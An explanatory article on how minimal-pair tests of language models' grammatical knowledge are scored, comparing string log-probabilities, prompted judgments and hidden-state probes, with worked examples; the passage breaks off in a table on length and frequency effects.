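# Scoring minimal-pair tests of language models: log-probability comparison or prompted judgment

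## What is a minimal-pair test, and how is it scored?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. A minimal-pair test is a way of finding out whether such a model has picked up one particular distinction in a language, for instance that plural subjects take plural verbs. The tester takes two sentences that differ in that one respect, one of which counts as correct, and records which of the two the model prefers. Linguists call the two sentences a minimal pair. For example:

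- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- \*The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The asterisk marks the sentence that counts as wrong. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used the example of the keys and the cabinet to explain why agreement makes a good test. The verb has to agree with "keys", but the noun next to it is the singular "cabinet". They call a noun like this an agreement attractor. A model that had only learned to match the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is", so choosing "are" requires at least a rough grasp of which noun is the subject.

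A person can see that the second sentence is wrong without seeing the first, but a model's probabilities come with no threshold between good and bad sentences. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) points out that no such threshold can exist. The probabilities of all sentences sum to at most one, so only finitely many sentences can lie above any positive threshold, and a language has infinitely many correct ones. In practice, a long correct sentence full of rare words will usually have a lower probability than a short wrong one. Pairing removes most of the effect of length and word rarity because, as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) notes, the two sentences have about the same length and nearly the same words.

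Language models can also be tested on unpaired sentences. One method trains a classifier on sentences that people have labelled good or bad, but Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) object in *BLiMP* that one then cannot separate what the language model knew from what the classifier learned. Another method compares every correct sentence in a collection with every incorrect one, even if they are unrelated, and counts how often the correct one scores higher. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this measure where a benchmark has no pairs. It needs no cut-off score, but the sentences being compared again differ in length and wording.

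Critics such as Evelina Leivada and colleagues, quoted in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), object to the pairing itself. They argue that people judge sentences without a comparison, so a model that needs one already differs from people. They are right about how people judge sentences, but whether that counts against the test depends on why a correct sentence should be more probable than its incorrect counterpart.

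### Log-probability comparison

A language model predicts text in tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one. Models split text differently, so a token in GPT-4o is not the same unit as a token in Gemini 2.0 Flash, as *LLMbench* (2026) warns. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far, and these probabilities sum to one.

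The probability of a sentence follows by the chain rule: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. The products are tiny, so testers take logarithms and add:

log P(sentence) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

This sum is the string log-probability. It is normally negative, and the sentence whose sum is closer to zero is more probable. Here is the calculation for the example, using invented probabilities, with each word as one token and the full stop left out.

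| Token | Probability, "are" sentence | Log | Probability, "is" sentence | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| keys | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| to | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| the | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| cabinet | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| are / is | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| on | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
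| table | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| **Sum** | | **−23.25** | | **−23.98** |

The first sentence's total log-probability is higher by 0.73, which makes it about twice as probable as the second, so the model gets the pair right. Both sentences are very improbable (the first has a probability of about 8 in 100 billion), but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on which sentence is more probable. The first five tokens contribute the same amount to both sums, so they cancel.

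The probabilities of the words after the verb do not cancel, because they depend on which verb came before. In the table, "on" is slightly more probable after "is" than after "are", which reduces the correct sentence's lead. If its probability after "is" were 0.15 instead of 0.06, the wrong sentence would score higher, even though the model would still favour "are" at the verb by more than two to one. Linzen and colleagues avoided this by comparing only the probabilities of the two verb forms after the shared beginning, which are 0.10 and 0.04 here. Warstadt and colleagues call this the one-prefix method. Their two-prefix method keeps the critical word fixed and changes the beginning, comparing the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability after "The key to the cabinet".

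They compared both prefix methods with whole-sentence scoring and found broadly similar accuracy when they averaged over many kinds of pair, but the method mattered for particular kinds. Transformer-XL, a model from 2019, did much worse on subject–verb agreement when the score included the irrelevant end of the sentence, while GPT-2 did better on some pronoun pairs with whole-sentence scoring. Whole-sentence scoring became the standard mostly because it works for pairs that have no single critical word. Some testers adjust the summed log-probability for sentence length or word frequency before comparing the sentences, which gives a normalised score.

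### Prompted judgment

The other way is to ask the model. How well this works depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may continue a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Testers can compute string log-probabilities or ask questions with either kind, though a base model often needs help, such as the word "Answer:" at the end of the prompt.

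A single-sentence question shows the model one sentence at a time. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, asked "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" and told the model to respond with Yes or No. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 and "No" 0.20 for the "are" sentence, and 0.60 and 0.40 for the "is" sentence. Hu and Levy judge each sentence separately, so the model has accepted both and is right about the first and wrong about the second. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compare the two "Yes" shares instead, so the pair counts as correct because 0.80 is higher than 0.60. Pasternak adds the log-probabilities of the two right answers and checks whether they exceed those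 of the two wrong ones, which always picks the same sentence as Ide and colleagues' rule. A score for "Yes/No prompting" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

A forced choice shows the model both sentences and asks which is better. In Hu and Levy's version, the sentences are numbered 1 and 2, and the model has to respond with a number. Models can favour a label or position regardless of the sentences. For example, a model might give "1" a probability of 0.70 when the "are" sentence comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, which makes it right in the first order and wrong in the second. Hu and Levy ran both orders and averaged the results, while Ide and colleagues randomised the order. Pasternak also ran both orders, but summed each sentence's log-probabilities across them before deciding. The example passes under his rule because 0.70 × 0.45 (right both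 times) is larger than 0.30 × 0.55 (wrong both times).

In all these examples the tester reads the probability of the answer token, and the model never writes anything. The tester can also let the model write its answer and read that, as a user would. The two methods can give different results. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared them on multiple-choice questions with six instruction-tuned models. For the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the most probable option letter at the first position differed from the option chosen in the written answer in 66% of opinion questions and 51% of knowledge questions. Many replies opened with something like "Sure", or declined to answer, so the first token did not give the model's answer. For the largest Llama 2 model both rates were about 13%. These models date from 2023 and the questions were not about grammar, so the percentages should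 not be carried over to current models, but the distinction between the two methods should still be kept.

When a model answers in writing, it may not give one of the permitted answers. Ide and colleagues saw this so often in trial runs that they used software to restrict the model's output to "A" or "B".

### Accuracy and access

One pair provides little evidence, so testers use hundreds or thousands and report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct sentence scores higher. A margin of 0.73 counts as much as a margin of 10. Guessing gives 50%, and a score well below that suggests that something is steering the model towards the wrong sentence. When testers ask the model about each sentence separately, a model that always answers "Yes" also gets 50%. For this case, Hu and Levy report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good sentences the model accepts and the share of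 bad ones it rejects.

Log-probability comparison requires more access to the model than prompting does, because the tester needs the probability of every token in a text they supply. They can get these probabilities from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With a closed model, they depend on the company's API (the interface through which outside programs use the model), and companies have cut back what their APIs return. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed arbitrary token log-probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before their paper was accepted.

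Reading the probability of an answer token requires less of an API, which only has to return probabilities for tokens the model generates. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes closed APIs that return only these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned any log-probabilities. Of the three big closed model families that Hsiao (2026) tested in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, only GPT still returned them. Claude never had, and Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro.

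Many of the strongest models do not provide the probabilities needed for log-probability scoring, so they can only be tested through their written answers. As a result, some comparisons mix the two scoring methods. *CxMP* (2026), a benchmark of pairs about the meaning of grammatical constructions, scores most of its models by log-probability but GPT-5 by forced choice, because GPT-5's probabilities are unavailable. A gap between GPT-5 and the other models could therefore come from the models or from the scoring.

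### From agreement tests to prompting

Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs, then the standard neural networks for language, on sentences from Wikipedia. Their language model chose the wrong verb form in only about 7% of cases overall, but most of the sentences were easy, and it did worse than chance on sentences with the most attractors. A far larger model from Google still failed on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict text was not enough to learn agreement. Marvin and Linzen then built about 350,000 pairs from templates and added other phenomena, including words like "ever" that need a negation, as in "No students have ever lived here" against "Most students have ever lived here". They compared whole sentences because such pairs differ at the first word but the error appears only later. They called the approach targeted syntactic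 evaluation, a name that is still used.

BLiMP (Warstadt et al., 2020) made minimal-pair tests a standard benchmark. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, which a program generated from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The sets cover 12 phenomena, from agreement to restrictions on where a question word can come from. Twenty people judged each of five pairs per set. The majority agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time, and individual judges agreed 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model tested, scored 81.5% overall. On subject–verb agreement it scored 89.0%, against 90.9% for people, which countered the pessimism of 2016. The labels are not perfect. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) re-examined the individual judgments and found that in 19 of 348 pairs no majority had chosen the supposedly correct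 sentence. The paper also notes that minimal-pair benchmarks now exist for more than a hundred languages.

Meanwhile, models had become good enough to question directly, so linguists who had never worked with token probabilities could now run tests. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for grammaticality judgments and concluded that it severely lacked understanding even of common words. Roni Katzir, partly from asking ChatGPT to compare two sentences, argued that such models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. Hu and Levy replied that a bad answer to a prompt is not conclusive, because a model's probabilities can contain a distinction that its answers miss. Pasternak is less sure that there is one true measure, and likens string probabilities to producing language and prompted answers to understanding it. The two measures often disagree. For example, a model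 might give "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" a higher probability than the same sentence with "is", but pick the "is" version when asked, which leaves it unclear which result to trust.

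## Why should the grammatical sentence be the more probable one?

Linguists have long held that the grammatical sentence need not be the more probable one. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that a sentence's probability and its grammaticality are different things, and gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nobody had any reason to say this, so its probability was close to zero. The same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", were just as improbable, yet English speakers hear only the first string as a sentence. In a passage that Hu and colleagues quote, Chomsky expected that if word sequences were ranked by their statistical resemblance to English, the grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list".

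Chomsky's famous sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" no longer works as a test, because it appears many times in training data. Futrell (2026) uses a new sentence of the same type, "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily". GPT-2 gives it a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and gives the reversed string about 2⁻⁹³, so the grammatical order is about eight times more probable. That is a small difference, since replacing one ordinary word with a rare one can lower a sentence's probability by more.

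An ungrammatical sentence can also be the more probable of two. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* compares "\*The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common mistake, with a longer, correct sentence that hardly anyone will ever need to say, about a cabinet key too rusty to go into its lock. Some linguists would want an ideal grammar to give every ungrammatical string a probability of zero. Hu and colleagues reply that this would be a defect in a language model, which has to handle text that real people write.

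Katzir concluded from all this that the difference between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. But he and Danny Fox grant that the two sometimes correspond closely enough for probability to be informative. Researchers who relied on this had mostly given a sentence or two of justification, saying that comparing paired sentences cancels out the effects of length and word frequency, and Hu and colleagues worked out what else has to cancel.

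### Messages and errors

Their account begins with how text comes about. Someone has a message to express, and either puts it into words according to the rules of the language or makes an error on the way. Write m for the message, and let g be 1 if the wording follows the rules and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a sentence s is then:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages m and both values of g

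The last term, P(m), is the message probability, the chance that anyone would express this message. The middle term is the chance that they get the wording right, or wrong. The first is the chance that this particular sentence results. We sum because one sentence can arise in several ways. "The moon emerges" normally comes from someone talking about one moon, but it could also come from someone who meant several moons and made a mistake.

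To get anything useful out of the formula, Hu and colleagues make some assumptions:

- Each message has exactly one correct sentence, and each correct sentence has exactly one message. Taken literally this is false, since "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event. They get round it by counting the choice of wording as part of the message.
- Most messages come out correctly. The chance of an error, ε, is small, and it varies much less from message to message than the probabilities of the messages themselves do.
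- Errors are usually slight. A faulty sentence tends to resemble the one the speaker was aiming at, and every further error makes the result less likely by another factor of about ε. If a speaker could make K different errors at a given step, any particular one has a chance of about ε/K.
- No sentence under test lies close to the correct wording of some vastly more probable message.

The derivation is short. A good sentence gets nearly all its probability from its own message, correctly expressed:

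P(good) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m), so log P(good) ≈ log P(m)

A bad sentence can only arise through an error. In principle, one has to add up all the messages whose correct sentences are one error away from it, then those two errors away, and so on, but the terms shrink so fast that Hu and colleagues keep only the one-error group. Call the combined probability of that group P(M₁). Then:

P(bad) ≈ (ε/K) × P(M₁)

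The message of the good sentence belongs to this group. Hu and colleagues assume that, across minimal pairs, P(M₁) is a roughly constant multiple of P(m). Folding that multiple and the 1/K into a single constant A gives:

log P(bad) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

Subtracting this from log P(good) leaves −log ε − log A, which doesn't depend on P(m). If the error rate ε is 0.01 and A is 1, the good sentence is 100 times more probable than the bad one, whether the sentences are about keys on a table or colourless ideas. Chomsky's objection is correct for sentences in general, but on these assumptions it doesn't apply within a well-matched pair.

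The comparison then depends on how well the two sentences are matched. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings made by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of them are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives the grammatical strings higher probabilities on average, but it also gives higher probabilities on average to strings with "moon", which people mention much more often than several moons. As a result, it gives the ungrammatical "\*The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

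These two strings look like a minimal pair because they differ by only one letter. But "\*The moon emerge" is also one letter away from "The moon emerges", which is what its writer most likely meant. Most of the bad string's probability comes from that much more common message, so A in the formula is no longer a modest constant. Hu and colleagues' definition excludes such pairs by requiring that a single error separate the two sentences and that the good sentence's message be the most likely reading of the bad one. In their walk-through, however, they count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings by edits alone, and this pair is one of the seven. A tester who builds pairs by changing one word can easily include such pairs too.

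The example of the keys and the cabinet has the same problem in a milder form, because "\*The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is also one change away from "The key to the cabinet is on the table". Suppose ε is 0.01, K is 10, and people talk about one key three times as often as about several. The two messages together are then four times as probable as the message about several keys alone, so the bad sentence has 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 times the probability of the good one. The good sentence is still 250 times as probable. With these values of ε and K, people would have to talk about one key about 1,000 times as often as about several for the two sentences to be equally probable.

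### When the message outweighs the error

Ratios of that size are not unusual once the two sentences differ in what they are about. Any model that knows something about the world should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because few people are called Cordelia. Hu and colleagues then ask what happens with this pair:

- Cordelia went to the store herself.
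- \*He went to the store herself.

Suppose the message about Cordelia has a probability of one in a billion, the message behind the second sentence is 1,000 times as probable, and the error rate ε is 0.01, with A again set to 1. The first sentence then has a probability of about one in a billion and the second has 1,000 × 0.01, or ten, in a billion, so the bad sentence is ten times as probable as the good one. The tester marks the model wrong, even though it cut the bad sentence's probability by a factor of 100 because of the error. With A at 1, a pair gives the wrong result whenever the bad sentence's message is more than 1/ε times as probable as the good sentence's. Comparing "He went to the store himself" with "\*He went to the store herself" would avoid the problem.

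Studies with loosely matched pairs can therefore make models look worse at grammar than they are, and Hu and colleagues name a 2023 study by Héctor Vázquez Martínez and colleagues as one that runs this risk. Loose matching can also inflate scores. If the bad sentences in a benchmark tend to express odder messages than the good ones, a model can score well on plausibility alone.

Another reason to interpret the size of the margin carefully is that, within a matched pair, it is roughly −log ε, so it reflects how often people make that error in writing. People often get agreement wrong after an intervening noun. A model that had learned both the agreement rule and how people write perfectly would therefore show a smaller margin on such pairs than on pairs with an error nobody makes. Hu and colleagues treat ε as nearly constant but acknowledge that it may vary, for example because speakers are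 more likely to make errors in a sentence with three nested clauses. A small margin may mean that the model has learned the rule poorly or that the error is common, and the probabilities alone don't show which.

### Tests on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the framework and tested them with four base models on about 280,000 existing pairs in English and Chinese. The English models were GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which has more than 500 times as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns). The Chinese models were a Chinese GPT-2 and a Chinese version of Llama-3-8B.

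If the two sentences of a pair share a message, then pairs with a probable good sentence should also have a probable bad one. Hu and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the good and bad sentences did correlate strongly in every dataset. They also predicted that the correlation would weaken as the two sentences differed more in meaning. To test this, they turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. They then sorted the pairs into ten groups by the distance between the two embeddings. The correlation generally fell from the closest group to the most distant.

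This result rules out the idea that a model's probabilities depend on grammaticality alone, since all ungrammatical sentences would then have probabilities near zero. But it only weakly supports the framework. The two sentences of a minimal pair share nearly all their words, so their log-probabilities would correlate under almost any account of how a model works, and pairs that differ more in meaning usually share fewer words.

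The comparison with human ratings is a harder test. Hu and colleagues took 1,883 English pairs based on examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. In earlier studies, native speakers had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. A rating depends partly on whether the message makes sense and partly on whether the wording is right. In a matched pair, the effect of the message should cancel out, as it does for log-probabilities, so the difference in ratings should correlate with the difference in log-probabilities. Many published examples are not closely matched. One English pair sets a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck against "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs that differed most in wording.

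In both languages, the rating gaps correlated with the log-probability gaps, and researchers have found similar results for Dutch. This is better evidence than the first test, because shared vocabulary can't explain why errors that people rate as worse also produce larger log-probability gaps. But the simplest version of the theory doesn't predict this correlation. If every pair contained exactly one error and all errors were equally rare, the gaps would all be the same size. The theory predicts a correlation only if errors differ in number or rarity, as real errors do.

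Hu and colleagues also expected this correlation to weaken as the sentences moved apart in meaning. It did in English, but the Chinese pairs showed no clear trend. They suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in distance, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect slightly different things, or that the Chinese embeddings were poorer. Splitting the 213 pairs into ten groups also leaves only about 20 in each, and fewer after the filter, which is too few to show whether the correlation is rising or falling. The Chinese result is therefore better read as inconclusive than as a failed prediction.

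### Unpaired sentences

The third prediction is that the method should stop working well once the sentences are no longer in pairs. To test this, Hu and colleagues pooled all the good and bad sentences of a dataset and computed the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of good sentences scoring above a cut-off against the share of bad sentences above it, as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly picked good sentence scores higher than a randomly picked bad one. An AUC of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means that the score doesn't help tell them apart.

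A model can get every pair right and still have a low AUC. Take three pairs with these invented log-probabilities:

| Pair | Good sentence | Bad sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −22 |
| 2 | −30 | −33 |
| 3 | −45 | −48 |

The good sentence is more probable than the bad one in all three rows, so accuracy is 100%. The AUC compares every good sentence with every bad one, which makes nine comparisons. The first good sentence is more probable than all three bad sentences, the second is more probable than two of them, and the third is more probable than one. That makes six out of nine, an AUC of 0.67. The third good sentence is less probable than the bad sentences of the other pairs because it expresses a rarer message, so no cut-off would separate all the good sentences from the bad ones.

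Hu and colleagues' derivation shows how far this can go. For a good and a bad sentence picked separately, the messages don't cancel:

log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ log P(m_good) − log P(m_bad) − log ε + log K

When the pool consists of broken-up minimal pairs, the messages of the good and bad sentences come from the same distribution, so the first two terms average out to zero and the error terms favour the good sentence. The AUC must then be above 0.5, by an amount that depends on how widely message probabilities vary. Suppose the error makes a bad sentence 100 times less probable, a difference of 4.6 in natural logarithms, and that log message probabilities follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2, the AUC is about 0.95. With 5 it falls to 0.74, and with 10 to 0.63, although the model still ranks every original pair correctly. If the sentences never came from pairs, the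 AUC can fall below 0.5 when the bad sentences happen to express the more probable messages.

The results fit this. On the English minimal-pair benchmarks, the two models got about 80% of pairs right. When the sentences were pooled, Hu and colleagues tried five scores, including mean log-probability per token, but no AUC exceeded 0.75. The best score was SLOR, which corrects for both length and word frequency. So Chomsky's expectation holds for a modern model with 70 billion parameters. A low AUC doesn't show whether a model has learned the grammar, because we would expect one both from a model that has learned it well and from a model that hasn't learned it at all.

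Language models almost always write grammatical sentences, even though they give many ungrammatical sentences higher probabilities than grammatical ones. Hu and colleagues call this counterintuitive and connect it to theoretical work in which generating valid sentences of a language is easier than identifying the language. But their own framework explains much of it. In it, an ungrammatical sentence can only arise through an error, so the total probability of all ungrammatical sentences can't exceed the error rate. If that rate is 1%, at least 99% of sentences drawn from the model will be grammatical. An ungrammatical sentence with a common message can still be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rare one.

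### Odd sentences and ungrammatical sentences

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, raise a different objection, that the usual minimal-pair design leaves only one possible reason for a drop in probability. They compare it to judging from a diner's face whether a dish has too much salt. If the dishes differ only in salt, a look of disgust will always indicate too much salt, but in an ordinary kitchen the cause might be too much oregano.

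They therefore took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and compared each with four variants. They scored the sentences by surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of probability, so each extra point halves the probability. They reasoned that if probability were a good stand-in for grammaticality, surprisal should rise most for the ungrammatical variant. They tested eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo models.

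| Variant | Ending in the example | Expected rise in surprisal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer but normal | cold beer | Smallest | Not reliably different from zero in any model |
| Pragmatically odd | cold tears | Small | No significant difference from the ungrammatical variant in seven models, larger in one |
| Semantically odd | cold laptops | Medium | Larger than for the ungrammatical variant in all eight models |
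| Ungrammatical | water cold | Largest | Larger than for the rarer variant in all eight models |

All three kinds of odd or faulty ending raised surprisal by at least 7.8 points more than the rarer ending did, a factor of more than 200 in probability. Surprisal was on average 2.3 to 4.7 points higher for the semantically odd sentences than for the ungrammatical ones, a factor of about 5 to 27. Leivada and colleagues conclude that ungrammaticality has no distinctive effect on the probabilities, and that probabilities are too crude to measure what a model knows about syntax.

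Hu and colleagues' framework accounts for these results. "John was craving a glass of cold laptops" correctly expresses a message that almost nobody would want to convey, so P(m) is tiny. "John was craving a glass of water cold" expresses an ordinary message, so P(m) is normal, but the error lowers the sentence's probability. Which sentence's probability falls further depends on whether the strange message is rarer than the word-order error, and the framework doesn't predict that. The expectation that the ungrammatical sentence should fall furthest comes from Leivada and colleagues' ranking of how serious the violations are. The results would refute the claim that low probability means ungrammaticality, but Hu and colleagues explicitly reject that claim. Of the four comparisons, only the ungrammatical one is a minimal pair in their sense, and its average difference went in the right direction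 in every model.

Leivada and colleagues also ask how the same measurement can reveal knowledge of grammar in one study and knowledge of the world in another, where models give "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". The answer depends on what the tester holds fixed. When two sentences carry the same message, only grammar can make their probabilities differ. The teacher and laptop sentences are both grammatical, so the difference in their probabilities must come from their messages.

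Their ungrammatical condition was also narrower than the conclusion suggests. All 50 sentences contained the same error, an adjective after its noun, and Leivada and colleagues acknowledge that other errors might give different results. They add that this order is normal in Spanish, which multilingual models have seen plenty of. Even English allows it when more words follow the adjective, as in "a glass of water cold enough to hurt", so the sentence could still turn out to be grammatical until the full stop. An error that no continuation could make grammatical might have lowered the probability more.

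The objection is still partly right, because string probability can't be used to determine which sentences are grammatical. For the comparison to mean anything, the tester must already know which sentence is grammatical and that the two messages match. Leivada and colleagues compare this to a questionnaire about life satisfaction. If one of two people has post-traumatic stress disorder, that person will probably score lower, but nobody could diagnose the disorder in a stranger from a low score.

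The framework also makes it fairly easy to excuse a model. When a model gets a pair wrong, its defender can say that the bad sentence must have had the more probable message, and nobody can observe a message's probability directly. Any check on the pairs therefore has to come before the scoring. Hu and colleagues' embedding distances are a partial safeguard because testers can compute them without the model's answers, but Hu and colleagues admit that the distances only approximate what the theory calls for. A tester could instead ask people to correct each bad sentence, and keep the pair only if most of them arrive at the good one.

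### A probe for grammaticality

A language model could represent grammaticality at an intermediate step in computing a string's probability, even if the probability itself doesn't clearly reflect it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (May 2026) looks for such a representation with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces for each token. The paper's probe is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as grammatical if the total is high enough.

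The researchers took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg books and damaged a copy of each. They inserted one to five random words, deleted one to five words, or shuffled five neighbouring words. "You must allow them some rest" might become "You allow must some them rest". They then trained the probe to tell originals from damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token, usually the full stop, and used held-out sentences to choose the best layer. Layers near the middle worked best. Claude Opus 4.6 checked a sample and judged about 94% of the damaged sentences unacceptable. The probe was not trained on linguists' examples, so any success on linguists' benchmarks must come from something more general than familiarity with such examples.

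They trained probes for six base models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the probes with the mean log-probability per token, which did better than the sum. Besides BLiMP, the tests included CoLA, a collection of single English sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and SyntaxGym, a smaller set of hand-designed English tests. They also tested the English-trained probes on sentences in six other languages. The table gives approximate ranges across the models (six for English, four for Dutch and Russian).

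| Benchmark | Measure | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Accuracy on pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP | AUC, unpaired | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.63–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | AUC | 0.51–0.54 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Dutch BLiMP | Accuracy on pairs | 75–86% | 69–84% |
| Dutch BLiMP | AUC, unpaired | 0.58–0.63 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Russian sentences | AUC | 0.44–0.47 | 0.58–0.65 |

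The probe's advantage is clearest on unpaired sentences, where string probability mostly reflects differences between messages. In Russian, string probability even did worse than chance. Hu and colleagues' derivation allows for this if the bad sentences carry more probable messages, but those sentences might also just contain more common words. The probe also did better than prompting the models for judgments with a few examples, on every English benchmark and in every model. When prompted, the smallest models performed close to chance.

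Results on pairs are more mixed. String probability beat the probe on the Dutch pairs in all four models, by 2 to 9 percentage points. It also did better in all six models on two kinds of English pair. For agreement between a pronoun and its noun, as in "The cats licked themselves" against "\*The cats licked itself", string probability was right 98–99% of the time and the probe 90–98%. For ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, string probability scored 82–89% and the probe 71–78%. The probe did far better on words like "ever" that need a negation, with 80–91% against 67–72%. It's unclear why the results differ in this way, since random damage to a sentence doesn't closely resemble any of these errors.

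The probe did substantially worse than string probability on pairs where both sentences are grammatical but one is implausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". That is a good sign for a measure of grammaticality, which should depend little on plausibility. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with string probability (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP), and adding string probability to the probe as an input brought no consistent improvement, so the probe does not simply reproduce the model's probabilities.

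This evidence counts against Katzir's claim that the distinction is foreign to language models, but it has limits. The probe learned to recognise damaged text, which only partly overlaps with ungrammatical text, since deleting a word can leave a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. On SyntaxGym, its AUC was below 0.7 in every model. More importantly, a probe can show that the hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it to predict the next word. The researchers claim only that models acquire the distinction "to some extent".

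The probe does make a failed minimal pair harder to interpret. In several of the English categories, the hidden states distinguish good sentences from bad ones more reliably than the output probabilities do. A failure therefore shows only that the distinction didn't reach the probabilities in that pair. Even when a tester has ruled out a mismatch between the messages, the model may still have learned the rule. In Dutch, and in the English pronoun pairs, relying on the probe alone would have underestimated the models.

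A correct result doesn't show that the model has learned the grammatical rule. Hu and colleagues' framework describes how text arises, and a model that predicts text well will give the grammatical sentence in a matched pair the higher probability, however it makes its predictions. It may rely on a cruder regularity that happens to give the same answer, such as which two words often appear side by side. String probabilities from a single pair can't distinguish this from knowledge of the rule, so testers have to build pairs in which the cruder regularity favours the wrong sentence, as Linzen and colleagues did with agreement attractors.

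## How do sentence length, word frequency and tokenisation distort the comparison?

Pairing should cancel the effects of sentence length and word frequency on string log-probability, but in many published pairs it does so only in part. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*, give an English example in which the good sentence is one word longer:

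- The bureaucrat was bribed deliberately.
- \*The bureaucrat bribes deliberately.

A log-probability can't be above zero, so each token lowers a sentence's total unless the model gives it a probability of 1. If a model gives "was" a probability of 0.1 after "The bureaucrat", the word lowers the good sentence's total by 2.3. The model then gets the pair right only if the other words favour the good sentence by more than 2.3. A longer sentence can still score higher, because an extra word also changes the probabilities of the words after it. In "She relied on him", the word "on" barely lowers the total because it is almost certain after "relied". In "\*She relied him", the word "him" is very improbable, so the longer sentence scores much higher.

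Word frequency has a similar effect. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, 2020) compares "the cat is big" with "the yak is big". The second sentence has a lower probability only because people rarely write about yaks. If both sentences of a pair contain "yak", the word lowers both sums and its effect largely cancels. Frequency can still distort the comparison through the words that differ. "Is" is more common than "are", so a model that generally leans towards common words will lean towards "is" after any subject.

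Tokenisation can change a score that divides by the number of tokens, even when the summed log probability stays the same. Suppose one model has "yodels" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.0003. Another model splits the word, giving "yodel" 0.001 and then "s" 0.3. The product is again 0.0003, but there is one more token to divide by. Tokenisers also tend to split rare words more than common ones, so a sentence with more tokens often has rarer words too.

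The table shows what remains in some common types of pair.

| Good sentence | Bad sentence | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| He drank cold water | He drank water cold | None in length or frequency |
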